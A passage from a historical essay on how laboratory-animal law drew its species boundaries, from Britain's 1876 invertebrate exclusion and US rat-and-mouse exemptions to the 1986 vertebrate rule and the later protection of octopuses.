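This does not show what the Commissioners thought about invertebrates, or whether they discussed them. They may have been unwilling to ask for any new Act. Anti-vivisectionists had the opportunity to raise the subject. The Spectator counted eighteen witnesses from their side, not including two from the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and one society sent six. The minutes of their evidence would show whether any of them mentioned invertebrates.

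By then, reformers in Parliament were concentrating on dogs. In April 1914 the Commons debated a bill to stop scientists experimenting on them. A supporter quoted Home Office returns for 1912, which listed 321 experiments on dogs and cats without anaesthetics and 567 cases in which scientists let the animals recover after serious operations. He assured the House that the bill did not stop vivisection and that scientists "can use any other animal they like" (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1914).

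The 1876 Act already gave dogs more protection than almost any other animal, and this bill to ban experiments on them would have widened the difference. The narrower ban was easier to defend than a ban on all experiments, which had failed repeatedly, and many voters owned dogs. But it meant that the most active reformers in Parliament were promising to let scientists go on using other vertebrates, which left little room for a campaign to protect animals the Act did not cover.

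### The question of 26 May 1919

The dog campaign returned after the First World War with the Dogs' Protection Bill. Its first clause would have banned any experiment likely to cause pain or disease "to any dog for any purpose whatsoever", even under anaesthetic (Hansard, 1919). The Commons debated the clause on 23 May 1919.

Three days later, Lieutenant-Colonel Walter Guinness asked the Home Secretary, Edward Shortt, in a written question whether the Home Office had "any power to regulate painful experiments on invertebrates", and whether Shortt would introduce legislation to extend the 1876 Act "so as to deal with this omission". Shortt replied that Section 22 "expressly excludes invertebrate animals from the provisions of the Act", and answered the second part "in the negative" (Hansard, 1919).

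Hansard does not record why Guinness asked, but the timing suggests a connection with the debate on dogs. He may have wanted to protect invertebrates and seen an opportunity while the House was discussing the Act. Or he may have been making Forsyth's old point about the beetle, to embarrass members who cared only about dogs. The word "omission" fits the first explanation slightly better, because it implies a gap that Parliament ought to fill. His surviving papers or his other speeches on animals might show which explanation is right.

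Shortt gave no reason for refusing. He may have believed that invertebrates felt no pain, but he could equally have thought the subject too minor for a government bill, or wanted to avoid reopening the 1876 Act during a fight over dogs. The government was certainly worried about the Dogs' Protection Bill's effect on research. Bonar Law told the Commons in July that this was why the Minister of Health had spoken for the government on the third reading, according to Hansard (1919). Shortt's answer is good evidence of how the Home Office interpreted the law, but very weak evidence that it thought lobsters felt no pain.

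Shortt's reply also left out the 1911 Act. Guinness had asked what the Home Office could regulate, and cruelty law gave it no power to license or inspect experiments, so Shortt had no need to mention the Act. But readers would probably have concluded that painful experiments on invertebrates were entirely outside the law, though this was uncertain.

### The Littlewood Committee

The Dogs' Protection Bill failed, and the 1876 Act continued unchanged. In 1963 the government appointed a departmental committee under Sir Sydney Littlewood to review the law on animal experiments, and it reported in 1965. Shortt had not given a reasoned official view of section 22, and the committee's report and the evidence submitted to it are the obvious places to look for one.

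Parliament did not pass a new Act after the committee's report, so section 22 survived along with the rest of the 1876 Act. Its survival is therefore not evidence of the committee's opinion of invertebrates.

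## The American line at warm-blooded animals

The United States had broad state cruelty laws by the late nineteenth century, but no federal law on laboratory animals until 1966. The 1966 Act covered six kinds of animal, and in 1970 Congress extended it to warm-blooded animals, meaning mammals and birds. This limit is close to the "cold-blooded" exemption the Commons rejected in 1876. The American law is narrower in one respect, because it also excludes rats and mice bred for research, which are the great majority of laboratory mammals.

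### "Any living creature" in New York

In 1866 New York made it an offence to torture certain farm animals "or other animal". That year Henry Bergh, who had just founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, prosecuted a ship's captain for carrying live turtles on their backs with ropes through their flippers. The magistrate dismissed the case. In 1867 the legislature passed a wider law that protected "any living creature". New York's cruelty law today defines "animal" to include "every living creature except a human being".

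These words cover a lobster or a wasp. But the 1867 Act exempted "properly conducted scientific experiments" under the authority of a medical college or university. After 1876, a New York professor could therefore perform experiments on a conscious dog for which a London professor needed a certificate, although New York's definition of "animal" was far wider than Britain's. Outside the laboratory, the prosecution had to show that the suffering was unjustifiable, so fishmongers and cooks were fairly safe. Court records might show whether anyone in nineteenth-century New York ever went to prison for cruelty to an invertebrate.

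Like the British Act of 1911, these were general cruelty laws, and they did not require any official to visit laboratories. Some states later added their own rules. Michigan had licensed laboratories that used animals since 1947, and its health director told Congress in 1966 that the system caused the laboratories no particular hardship. But in *Senate Report 1281 on 1966 Animal Welfare Act* (1966), the Senate Committee on Commerce concluded that state laws had failed to stop pet thieves who worked across state lines or to ensure decent conditions on dealers' premises.

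### Stolen dogs and the Act of 1966

Congress could have adopted the British boundary. In 1963 Senators Joseph Clark and Maurine Neuberger introduced a bill on "vertebrate animals" in federally funded experiments, according to the Animal Welfare Institute (1963), a campaigning group that supported it. A House bill of the same year, H.R. 4840, defined "laboratory animal" as "any living vertebrate animal" used or intended for use in research. Clark tried again in 1965. Several newspapers remarked that his new bill followed the British Act of 1876, according to *Laboratory Animals* (LLRX, 2005), a guide to the American law's history by the law librarian Deborah Paulus-Jagric.

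Public anger about stolen pets shaped the American law. On 4 February 1966 *Life* magazine published photographs of starving dogs at a Maryland dealer's compound under the headline "Concentration Camps for Dogs". The House Agriculture Committee received more than 30,000 letters and cards. Texas congressman W. R. Poage had a bill that covered "all vertebrates which are used for research", though he expected it to affect mainly dogs and cats (Animal Welfare Institute, 1966). The later version that the House debated on 28 April covered only dogs and cats. One supporter said that it protected animals "up to the door of the laboratory" and no further (Congressional Record, *U.S. House of Rep. Debate on Animal Welfare Act*, 1966).

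The Senate committee had also heard evidence of cramped cages inside laboratories, and it added four more kinds of animal. Its report lists them but gives no reason for the choice. *Public Law 89-544* (1966) defined "animal" as "live dogs, cats, monkeys (nonhuman primate mammals), guinea pigs, hamsters, and rabbits".

The Act gave even the animals on this short list limited protection. An institution came under the Act only if it used dogs or cats, so a laboratory that kept only rabbits was exempt. According to Congress's conference report (1966), the aim was to cover major research facilities and leave out thousands of hospitals, clinics and schools. The Act also gave the Secretary of Agriculture no power over an animal "during actual research or experimentation", and the laboratory decided when research began and ended. Unlike the British Act, which regulated painful experiments and hardly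 dealt with cages, the American one regulated cages, food and transport but left experiments to the scientists.

The list omitted white mice, which were already very common in laboratories. The Animal Welfare Institute's newsletter that announced Poage's bill also described an experiment by Helene Artsay, a veterinary student in Michigan, who gave mice a choice between two connected cages. When one cage had a floor of cedar shavings and the other had wire mesh over the shavings, all four mice spent about 98% of the daytime, when they mostly slept, on the soft floor. Four mice are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that mice could benefit from a rule about cages.

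### Warm-blooded animals, at the Secretary's discretion

In 1970 Congressman William Whitehurst proposed extending the Act to all warm-blooded animals. At the June hearings, most of the practical objections concerned money and paperwork (House Committee on Agriculture, *Care of Animals Used for Research, Experimentation, Exhibition*, 1970).

Maurice Visscher, a physiologist who spoke for the National Society for Medical Research, supported the bill's basic principles but warned that keeping records on "several million mice, rats, and chickens" would be a problem. He suggested giving the Secretary of Agriculture some discretion. Charles Hobbs, speaking for the American Society of Animal Science, wanted farm animals left out. Francis Mulhern of the Department of Agriculture said that it was enforcing the existing Act on about $337,000 a year, and that extending regulation in research alone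 would cost at least another $1 million.

Visscher and Hobbs got most of what they wanted. The 1970 Act kept the original list, changed "live" to "live or dead", and added "such other warm-blooded animals as the Secretary may determine is being used" for research or exhibition, or as a pet. It excluded farm animals used for food or in research on farming.

The House Committee on Agriculture's *1970 Amendments to AWA, House Report No. 91-1651* (1970) describes the bill as part of a commitment to "the ethic of kindness to dumb animals" and quotes a writer of 1885 on God's justice to "the least of his creatures". The report's statement of the bill's purposes does not explain why this kindness should extend only to warm-blooded animals. In 1876, by contrast, Playfair had offered a theory that frogs and fish feel less than mammals do.

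### The exclusion of rats, mice and birds

On 24 December 1971, a year to the day after the amended Act became law, the Department of Agriculture published new regulations. They repeated the reference to warm-blooded animals but added, "Such term excludes birds, … rats and mice". Mulhern, who had testified about the cost, had introduced the proposed rules as changes the new Act required, with some updating and correction.

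The Department received comments from 352 people on the proposed rules and listed the definition of "animal" among the topics they raised. It did not report what they wrote about the definition or explain why it chose the exclusion. When Paulus-Jagric asked for the comments in 2004, an official told her that the archive had probably destroyed them in 1991. Mulhern's testimony before the decision makes cost the most likely reason, and the Department relied on cost when it later defended the rule.

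It is hard to say whether the Department had the power to do this. The House committee had said that it expected the Secretary to add species "as permitted by available funds and manpower", which suggests that he could take his time. But the Act's wording allowed him to determine which animals laboratories were using, and he could not reasonably have determined that they were not using mice. Excluding a species by name is also different from postponing its coverage until money is available.

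In 1989 the Department refused a request from more than a thousand commenters to include rats, mice and birds. It said writing standards for them would take time and delay its other rules. It also narrowed the exclusion of rodents to those "bred for use in research", since it had always regulated wild ones. The following year it estimated that full coverage would add about 2,324 research sites to the 2,410 it already regulated. The extra inspections would cost at least $3.5 million a year, roughly a third of its budget for animal care.

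Animal welfare groups sued, and in 1992 a federal district court held that the exclusion was arbitrary. In 1994 an appeals court threw out that ruling without deciding whether the exclusion was lawful, because it found that the plaintiffs had no right to bring the case. One plaintiff was a psychobiologist who used rats and mice in her own research.

The Alternatives Research and Development Foundation, which promotes substitutes for animal experiments, got further. It petitioned the Department in 1998 and sued in 1999, and in June 2000 a judge refused to dismiss its case. The Department thought it might well lose, so it settled in September and agreed to write rules for all three groups of animals.

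### Congress writes the exclusion into the Act

The settlement lasted about a month before Congress blocked it. Research organisations, including the National Association for Biomedical Research and the Association of American Medical Colleges, had opposed the settlement. In October 2000 the agriculture spending bill barred the Department from using its funds to change the definition of "animal" during the coming year. *Science* reported that Senator Thad Cochran had added the clause after the dean of a Mississippi medical school telephoned him for help. Paulus-Jagric found no sign of this in the congressional record, where the wording first appears in a bill by Representative Joe Skeen. Both accounts could be true, since a senator can have a clause added without leaving a record.

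Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina then proposed an amendment to settle the matter permanently. The Act's definition of "animal" now excludes "birds, rats of the genus Rattus, and mice of the genus Mus" that are "bred for use in research". President Bush signed the amendment into law as part of a farm bill in May 2002. Discover's *Congress Suspends Animal Rights for Rats, Mice and Birds* describes it as a last-minute addition that the Senate passed by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. But Helms had submitted it in December 2001 and spoken for it in February 2002.

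Helms told the Senate that covering these animals would cost researchers up to $280 million a year in reporting and paperwork. This is eighty times the Department's estimate, but the Department had counted the cost of its own inspectors, not the burden on laboratories. Congress ordered a study of the costs in a second Helms amendment but did not fund it, and the National Research Council never wrote it.

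Helms and his allies also argued that other rules already protected rodents. In the arguments Paulus-Jagric quotes, neither Helms nor the Department claims that a rat feels less than a hamster. The researchers' case depended on the number of rats and mice.

The exclusion produces some odd results. Under the Act, a laboratory hamster is an animal but a laboratory mouse is not, although a wild mouse trapped for an experiment is. American federal law also protects wild rats but not laboratory rats, whereas English cruelty law in 1874 left out wild rats.

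The old regulation had excluded all birds, but the 2002 wording, with two extra commas, excluded only those bred for research. In 2004 the Department asked for comments on standards for other birds, but it did not issue the standards until 2023.

### How many animals the exclusion leaves out

Laboratories do not have to tell the Department how many rats and mice they use, so every total is an estimate. A 1986 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that researchers used 17 to 22 million animals or more in 1983, including 12 to 15 million rats and mice. By the time of the Helms amendment the usual figure was 23 million. The science writer Janet Raloff wrote that rats, mice and birds made up about 95% of the animals the Act was meant to protect.

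Larry Carbone's *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* (2021) gives the highest estimate, 111.5 million rats and mice a year. Carbone obtained figures from 16 large institutions and found that rats and mice made up about 99.3% of their mammals. He assumed the same ratio held across all American laboratories, which reported using 780,070 mammals covered by the Act in 2017–18.

This total depends heavily on the percentage. If the true national share were 98%, the same calculation would give about 38 million. The 16 institutions may also be unusual, since smaller colleges and private companies could have a different mix of animals. *Fracture Healing Research*, a review article, gives a much lower range of 11 to 23 million for all research animals. But the share left out is much less uncertain than the total. Even if laboratories used only 11 million animals, the 780,070 reported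 would be about 7%.

### A second line at the backbone

The rules Helms had in mind include the Public Health Service's policy on laboratory animals, which applies to research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The policy defines "animal" as "any live, vertebrate animal" used or intended for use in research, nearly the same definition as in the failed House bill of 1963. It therefore covers mice, rats and birds, as St. Olaf College's *Laws, Regulations, and Guidelines* explains, as well as frogs and fish. According to the National Academies' *How Do Laws and Regulations Govern the Use and Care of Animals?*, the Health Research Extension Act gave much of the policy the force of law in 1985.

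The policy is a condition of funding, and an institution must give the NIH a written assurance that explains how it complies. Under the Animal Welfare Act, the Department's inspectors make unannounced visits, but Carbone notes that government veterinarians do not inspect rat and mouse laboratories. A college or company that uses only laboratory mice and takes no federal money can be outside both systems.

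| Animal in a laboratory | Animal Welfare Act | Public Health Service policy, if the NIH funds the work |
|---|---|---|
| Dog or hamster | Covered | Covered |
| Mouse bred for research | Not covered | Covered |
| Wild mouse trapped for research | Covered | Covered |
| Frog or fish | Not covered | Covered |
| Lobster | Not covered | Not covered |

The Congressional Record lists a 1989 House bill to include mice, rats and birds in the Act, and its 2012 index lists another, but neither became law. USDA's *Animal Welfare Act* quotes the regulations as they stood in 2025, which still cover "any other warmblooded animal" besides the six named in 1966. The Animal Welfare Institute's *Animal Welfare Act* gives the same exclusion that Helms wrote. A laboratory mouse in New York is an animal under the state's cruelty law, and under federal funding rules if the NIH pays for the experiment, but not under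 the Animal Welfare Act.

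## The vertebrate rule in British and European law of 1986

Britain kept the 1876 Act for 110 years. Its replacement, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, became law on 20 May 1986 and protected "any living vertebrate other than man". Two European bodies adopted the same boundary that year. The Council of Europe, which is separate from today's European Union, opened a convention on experimental animals for signature on 18 March, and the European Economic Community (EEC), the Union's forerunner, adopted Directive 86/609/EEC in November.

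The convention covers live non-human vertebrates, including larvae that can live on their own but not foetuses or embryos. The directive defines "animal" in almost the same words. It bound every member of the EEC, whereas states could choose whether to ratify the convention.

### From an exclusion to a definition

The 1986 Act replaced the old exclusion of invertebrates with a definition of protected animals that covered only vertebrates. Anybody could still experiment on a lobster without a licence, but the drafters now had to settle several questions that Parliament had left open in 1876.

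The Act uses the zoological definition of a vertebrate, any animal of "the Sub-phylum Vertebrata of the Phylum Chordata", and counts every other animal as an invertebrate. Naming the sub-phylum makes clear that the Act excludes the few chordates without backbones, such as sea squirts. The words "other than man" resolve Playfair's objection of 1883 about the doctor and the castor oil.

The Act's protection starts halfway through gestation or incubation for mammals, birds and reptiles. For other vertebrates it starts when they can feed themselves, so the Act covers tadpoles but not frogspawn.

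The Lords spent more time debating when protection ends. In 1876 Carnarvon had told them that some animals showed signs of sensation after losing their heads. The 1985 bill had treated an animal as alive until, among other possibilities, its central nervous system, including the spinal cord, was destroyed. According to Hansard (1985), on 12 December 1985 the Home Office minister Lord Glenarthur changed this to the destruction of its brain. He said that destroying the brain removed all capacity for feeling even if the spinal cord survived. Huxley had argued the same about headless frogs, against Lewes, and no peer now took Lewes's side. Under the Act, a frog counts as dead once its brain is completely destroyed, even if it still draws up its leg when its toe is pinched.

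Lord Adrian, a physiologist and vice-chancellor of Cambridge, wanted to go further and exempt work on decerebrate animals from the licensing rules. These animals have had the cerebral hemispheres and some neighbouring parts of the brain removed, but they still breathe and their hearts still beat. Adrian argued that a mammal or bird in this state could not suffer, and that medical students needed such animals for practical classes. He admitted he was less sure about fish and amphibians.

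Glenarthur agreed that decerebrate mammals, and probably birds, could not feel pain, but he rejected the amendment, saying that whether or not they felt pain, these were living animals "whose dignity we have a duty to respect". Adrian withdrew his proposal. The government was willing to protect some vertebrates that it believed could not feel pain, but four months later it refused to protect octopuses because nobody had shown that they could feel pain.

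The rest of the system was much stricter than the one it replaced. The 1986 Act covers any scientific procedure that may cause a protected animal "pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm". A scientist needs a personal licence and a project licence for the programme of work, and must work at a place named in both. The Home Secretary must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit, which the 1876 Act had not required. The Home Secretary can license work on cats, dogs, primates or members of the horse family only if no other species is suitable or obtainable. These were roughly the "aristocracy of animals" of 1876, with monkeys added.

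### Who borrowed from whom

Britain and the Council of Europe prepared their texts over the same years. Most of the dates below come from Hansard and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the European Convention for the Protection of Vertebrate Animals* (1986).

| Year | Britain | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | | The Council of Europe's Assembly asks for international rules on experiments on "live animals" |
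| 1978 | | A committee of experts starts work on a convention |
| 1979 | The Earl of Halsbury and Peter Fry MP introduce rival bills to replace the 1876 Act | |
| 1981 | The Home Secretary's advisory committee reports on a new law | |
| 1983 | White Paper, a statement of government plans, 12 May | The experts send their draft to the Committee of Ministers, 29 April |
| 1985 | Second White Paper, 15 May; bill introduced, 14 November | The ministers adopt the convention, 31 May |
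| 1986 | The Act becomes law, 20 May | The convention opens for signature, 18 March; the EEC adopts its directive, November |

British research law had protected only vertebrates since 1876, so Britain did not need to borrow that boundary from Europe. But the government wrote its new law with the convention in mind. In October 1982, the minister Timothy Raison said that Britain would legislate once there was final agreement on the draft and Parliament had time (Hansard, 1982). When the first White Paper appeared, the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told the Commons that it drew especially on his advisory committee's recommendations and on the draft convention (Hansard, 1983).

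Britain also influenced the European convention. Halsbury told the Lords in 1979 that one purpose of his bill was to give the Council of Europe's working party a lead, based on Britain's "100 years of experience" (Hansard (1979)). G. Pratt, a British official, was the second of the expert committee's three successive chairmen, after a Frenchman and before a Norwegian. Introducing the government's bill in November 1985, Glenarthur said that the United Kingdom had "played a leading part in drafting" the convention (Hansard (1985)).

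The Assembly's 1971 request did not mention vertebrates. By May 1982 the draft evidently did, because a British MP, Andrew Bowden, called it the convention "for the protection of vertebrate animals" in a question to the Home Office (Hansard (1982)). So the experts had probably settled on the boundary at least a year before the first White Paper. British officials had taken part in their discussions.

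Britain was not the only possible source of the rule, because West Germany already had a version of it. The West German animal protection law of 1972 protected animals in general, but some of its rules applied only to vertebrates. For example, it made killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause a crime. According to the explanatory report, the experts had studied existing and proposed laws in several European countries, but the report does not name the countries. The experts could have taken the category from either West German or British law.

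The West Germans may well have arrived at the vertebrate limit independently. The British exclusion concerned only experiments, while the West German offence concerned killing in general, and the drafters could have found the word "vertebrate" in any zoology textbook. The parliamentary papers on the 1972 law might show whether they considered the British Act. The directive came last, and its borrowing is easier to see because its definition closely follows the convention's.

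### What the convention's drafters gave as their reason

The explanatory report deals with invertebrates in one sentence, which records the experts' view that extending the convention to animals other than vertebrates "was not justified at present". The words "at present" suggest that they expected the question to come up again. The report does not mention any evidence about pain or make clear whether the obstacle was scientific doubt, cost or the difficulty of getting governments to agree.

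The preamble to the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Protection of Vertebrate Animals* (1986) recognises "a moral obligation to respect all animals" and to consider their capacity for suffering, but the convention protects only vertebrates. Its permitted purposes for experiments include preventing and treating disease in invertebrates, and the explanatory report says that this was meant to improve the well-being of all forms of animal life. A scientist could therefore justify an experiment on a mouse by its possible benefit to honeybees, but the convention would not apply to an experiment on the bees.

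Article 4 allowed member states to adopt stricter national measures, and Britain did so on pain. Whitelaw said he would allow no exception to the ban on pain that was both severe and enduring, although the convention would have permitted one. The British government kept to the convention's minimum on which animals to protect.

Neither the British nor the European drafters seem to have been under much pressure over the limit to vertebrates. Glenarthur explained the definition to the Lords in a single sentence and gave no reason for stopping at vertebrates. When the Lords examined the bill clause by clause, the only amendments to the definition concerned the moment of death. The Bishop of Birmingham had welcomed the inclusion of vertebrates before birth or hatching (Hansard (1985)).

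### The octopus amendment

In the Commons, Richard Livsey, the MP for Brecon and Radnor, had proposed in committee to add cephalopods, the group of molluscs that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. He tried again on 21 April 1986. According to Hansard (1986), his amendment would have added "invertebrates of the phylum mollusca, class cephalopoda" to the definition of a protected animal. He said that these animals had complex nervous systems, that scientists regarded them as intelligent, and that they perhaps suffered in experiments.

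Livsey also said that the amendment was "in line with the draft EEC directive", and nobody contradicted him. If he was right, a draft covered cephalopods seven months before the EEC adopted a directive limited to vertebrates. Either the governments removed the cephalopods or Livsey had misunderstood the draft. The EEC's successive drafts should settle this, and they may also explain why the final version followed the convention.

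David Mellor, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, had explained the government's view in a letter to Livsey three days earlier. He accepted that some cephalopods were "highly organised and behaviourally sophisticated creatures", but wrote that there had been "no adequate demonstration" that they could feel pain or otherwise suffer "in the way that we understand these concepts in respect of vertebrates".

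In the debate Mellor was more cautious, saying that nobody knew whether cephalopods could feel pain and that MPs were not the people to find out. The government had twice asked its advisory committee whether to include them, and both times it advised against it. Mellor would not throw "that advice back in the committee's face". The new law would replace the committee with a statutory Animal Procedures Committee, and he said he would act if the new committee advised him to. Until then, he said, a decision either way would be "prejudice on my part".

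Peter Fry, whose own 1979 bill had not become law, objected that Parliament was handing its job to a committee. He also found it "very tenuous" to justify experiments on an animal by saying that nobody knew how much pain it would suffer, and he asked for research to answer the question as soon as possible.

Mellor had the stronger argument in the first exchange. Ministers had good reason to ask experts about octopus nerves, and the House could still debate whatever followed. Labour's Robin Corbett agreed with him, and so did Sir Gerard Vaughan, although Vaughan thought Livsey had been right to raise the matter.

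Fry's second objection is much harder to answer. Mellor spoke as if leaving octopuses out were neutral while the experts made up their minds, but meanwhile a scientist could cut open a conscious octopus without a licence. Nobody had asked for similar proof before protecting each kind of vertebrate. In 1876 the Commons kept frogs and fish in the law although witnesses disagreed about whether frogs felt pain. The Royal Commission had urged caution in such cases.

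The standard in Mellor's letter was also demanding because it used vertebrates as the measure. An octopus's nervous system is built very differently from a mammal's, so its pain, if it has any, might differ too. But a law that carries prison sentences needs some threshold, or the same argument from ignorance would extend to snails and jellyfish. Mellor could have required less evidence to protect an animal as a precaution than to prove that it feels pain, but he did not discuss that possibility.

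The advisory committee's reasons are hard to trace. Mellor told the Commons on another occasion that it had published two reports since 1979, one on a toxicity test and one on the framework for a new law (Hansard's *Animal Experiments*). If the committee ever explained its refusals in print, it more likely did so in the second report. The committee's two answers show that ministers had put the question to scientists, which the Home Office gave no sign of having done in 1919.

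The committee knew cephalopods mainly as laboratory animals. Vaughan told the House that scientists often studied octopuses and squid because their nervous systems were highly developed. Livsey mentioned experiments on "the giant squid", but he probably meant the giant nerve fibres of ordinary squid. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had won a Nobel Prize in 1963 for their work on these fibres. Huxley, whose grandfather sat on the Commission of 1875, joined the advisory committee in November 1985. He may have had no part in either refusal, and there is no evidence that the committee was protecting its members' research. But physiologists by then had a practical interest in squid that few had in 1876.

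The new Act may have increased that interest. The Home Secretary could not grant a project licence unless the applicant had considered whether the same result could be reached "by means not involving the use of protected animals". The drafters were presumably thinking of cell cultures and other methods that need no live animals, but the wording also covered experiments on live octopuses. A scientist who switched from rats to octopuses would therefore have been doing what the Act encouraged.

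Livsey withdrew his amendment without a vote.

### The power to extend

Mellor could wait because the bill let a minister add invertebrates later without a new Act. Under section 1(3), the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, may by order "extend the definition of protected animal so as to include invertebrates of any description". Under the 1876 Act, Parliament would have had to pass a new law to do this, which is why Shortt's answer to Guinness in 1919 had been so brief. Another MP, Michael Stern, asked almost the same question in March 1986. Mellor replied that the government had "no present plans" to control experiments on invertebrates, but that the bill contained a power to do so (Hansard (1986)).

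Halsbury's bill of 1979 contained an earlier form of this power. It listed the protected species in a schedule that the minister could lengthen or shorten by regulation. Halsbury explained that later generations might learn of "life forms which might need more protection" than his own thought necessary. The 1986 power is narrower. A minister can add invertebrates but cannot remove vertebrates, although he can change the stage of development at which protection begins.

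The phrase "of any description" lets the minister name one species or a whole class, and on a literal reading he could add every invertebrate. The American power of 1970 was similar, but it let the Secretary of Agriculture add only warm-blooded animals. Once the minister makes an order, the full system of licences applies to the new animals. The order can also set the age at which protection begins, since the Act's general rule on foetuses and larvae refers only to vertebrates.

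The section does not require the minister to consult anyone. Section 9 of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires him to consult an inspector before granting a licence or certificate, and allows him to consult the Animal Procedures Committee as well, but it does not cover orders that extend the Act. Corbett told the Commons that such orders would be "subject to debate and decision in the House", which he regarded as one of the bill's advantages.

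Section 1(3) also sets no test of evidence and does not mention pain, nervous systems or scientific opinion. Under its wording, a minister could have added snails for purely personal reasons, or refused to add octopuses after the committee had unanimously recommended it. The courts can overturn a wholly irrational decision, but that is a very loose limit.

The requirements came from Mellor instead. He promised to act on positive advice from the Animal Procedures Committee, and his letter implied that the advice would have to rest on an adequate demonstration that the animal could suffer. According to Glenarthur, two-thirds of the committee's members had to be scientists, but no more than half of all its members could be current or recent licence holders. Mellor suspected that later ministers would also want to follow the committee's advice, but his requirements did not bind them. A successor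 could have asked for stronger evidence or accepted weaker evidence without amending the Act.

This arrangement made the boundary much easier to move, but it left the initiative with the government. Until a minister was persuaded to act, an animal outside the boundary had no protection under the Act, however good the evidence for including it. *Octopus*, a page by Understanding Animal Research, a British group that defends animal research, dates the first extension to 1993, when the Act began to protect a single species, the common octopus.

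## The admission of octopuses, crabs and lobsters

The common octopus, *Octopus vulgaris*, was the first invertebrate protected by British research law. On 23 August 1993 the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, made the Home Office's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act (Amendment) Order 1993* (1993), using a power in the 1986 Act to extend its protection to more animals. From 1 October the Act protected any common octopus old enough to feed itself.

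Over the next thirty years lawmakers added the other cephalopods to research law, and then included cephalopods and decapods (crustaceans such as crabs, lobsters and prawns) in an Act on government policy. They did not extend British research law to decapods, or general cruelty law to either group.

### One species of octopus

The 1993 order also added the quail to a list of animals that laboratories had to obtain from approved breeders and suppliers. According to its explanatory note, the European directive of 1986 required this. The note gives no reason for adding the octopus, and the directive cannot have been the reason, since it covered only vertebrates.

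According to Understanding Animal Research, the change followed a review of evidence about the octopus's well-developed nervous system and its "potential capacity to experience pain and suffering". This was a looser test than the one David Mellor set in 1986, when he refused to add cephalopods without an "adequate demonstration" that they could suffer. Mellor had promised to act if the new Animal Procedures Committee advised it, so the committee had probably recommended the change, though the order does not mention any advice.

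The order also gives no reason for covering only one species. The most likely reason is that biologists knew the common octopus best. The British zoologist J. Z. Young and his colleagues had spent decades studying its brain and how it learns at the marine laboratory in Naples, so the evidence came from the animal that scientists had experimented on most.

The resulting law was very narrow. In April 1994 the Labour MP John McAllion asked which species of octopus scientists were using in procedures that might cause pain. The minister, Charles Wardle, replied that any use of the common octopus would appear in the annual statistics, but that work on other octopus species did not need a project licence (Hansard (1994)). A scientist could therefore avoid the Act by using the curled octopus, which lives all round the British coast. Official figures on painful experiments, which had left out every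 invertebrate since the 1870s, now had to include the common octopus.

### The European opinion of 2005

The next proposal came from the European Union and went much further. While preparing to replace the 1986 directive, the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's advisory agency on food and animal health, whether invertebrates and foetuses could experience pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. EFSA's animal welfare panel adopted its opinion on 14 November 2005.

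The panel answered yes for some invertebrates. In its announcement, EFSA named cephalopods, decapods and cyclostomes (the jawless lampreys and hagfish). It added that the panel had considered only scientific evidence, not ethical, economic or cultural factors.

The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's *Ascribing sentience to animals and case study of the evidence for sentience* summarises what EFSA reported about cephalopods. Their skin has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli. They release adrenal hormones in situations that would cause pain and distress in people. They learn to avoid electric shocks, remember what they have learned, and differ from one another in temperament. EFSA considered the structure and function of their brains sufficient for them to experience pain.

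The panel concluded that these animals "fall into the same category of animals as those that are at present protected", without saying outright that they were sentient. By this test of consistency, if the evidence for an octopus was about as good as the evidence for a trout or a frog, the law had no scientific reason to treat them differently. Mellor had asked for a demonstration only in the case of cephalopods.

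The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, objected in a letter to the Commission of 18 July 2006, signed by Eric Keverne, that the panel had concentrated on learning, memory and sensitive responses "without clearly demonstrating the ability/inability to suffer". Kirkwood (2006), in *Royal Society comments on European Food Safety Authority Report*, replied that there is no scientific test for the capacity to suffer, that which species have it "is a matter of judgment", and that scientists do not agree on the criteria for judging.

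The Royal Society was right that learning is not suffering, since a thermostat with a memory could learn to avoid a temperature. But the objection applies equally to fish, whose pain scientists infer from the same kinds of evidence, and the Society did not ask for fish to be taken out of the law in its letter as Kirkwood reports it. A critic who accepts the existing boundary needs some reason to demand stronger evidence for octopuses than for trout. The best available reason is that trout are more closely related to us and have brains built on the same general plan as ours, which makes it somewhat more likely that similar behaviour has a similar cause. That difference of degree would not have ruled out protecting octopuses as a precaution.

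### How the decapods fell out of the directive

In 2008 the Commission proposed a new directive that covered all three of EFSA's groups. The proposal said it was "necessary" to include certain invertebrates because there was scientific evidence that they may be able to feel pain.

The European Parliament's agriculture committee shortened the list. Its report, which the British Conservative Neil Parish steered through the committee, gives its reasons beside each amendment (European Parliament, 2009).

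| Commission's proposal | Committee's amendment | Committee's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Including invertebrates is "necessary", "as there is" evidence | Including them is "desirable", "where there is" evidence | The wording would regulate very large numbers of animals that would not benefit |
| Covers larvae that can feed themselves | Larvae of invertebrates removed | None given |
| Cyclostomes | Deleted | A "huge bureaucratic impact" and higher reported totals, with no gain in welfare |
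| All decapods | Only true crabs, and the group that contains clawed lobsters and crayfish | EFSA had described only the large, "walking" decapods as having a pain system and some awareness |

Only the last of these reasons concerns whether an animal can suffer. The others concern the number of animals and the work of counting them, which had also been the main American arguments for excluding rats and mice. These practical reasons have some force for prawns, which laboratories can keep in thousands, but they hardly apply to lampreys, which few laboratories use.

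The committee's reading of EFSA is also questionable. EFSA's announcement had listed "lobsters, crabs, prawns, etc." as the decapods whose welfare needed improving. If walking was the test, the committee applied it badly, since hermit crabs and spiny lobsters also walk but belong to neither of the two groups it kept.

Parliament nonetheless accepted this version. Annex I of the European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2009), adopted on 5 May, lists cephalopods and the two groups of decapods. At this stage, a majority of elected members had voted to protect crabs and lobsters in laboratories.

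The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then had to agree. Its position of 3 June 2010 adopted most of Parliament's amendments, at least in spirit, and made further changes after thorough negotiation with Parliament, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010). The text now covered cephalopods, "for instance squids", as EUbusiness reported, but no longer covered decapods.

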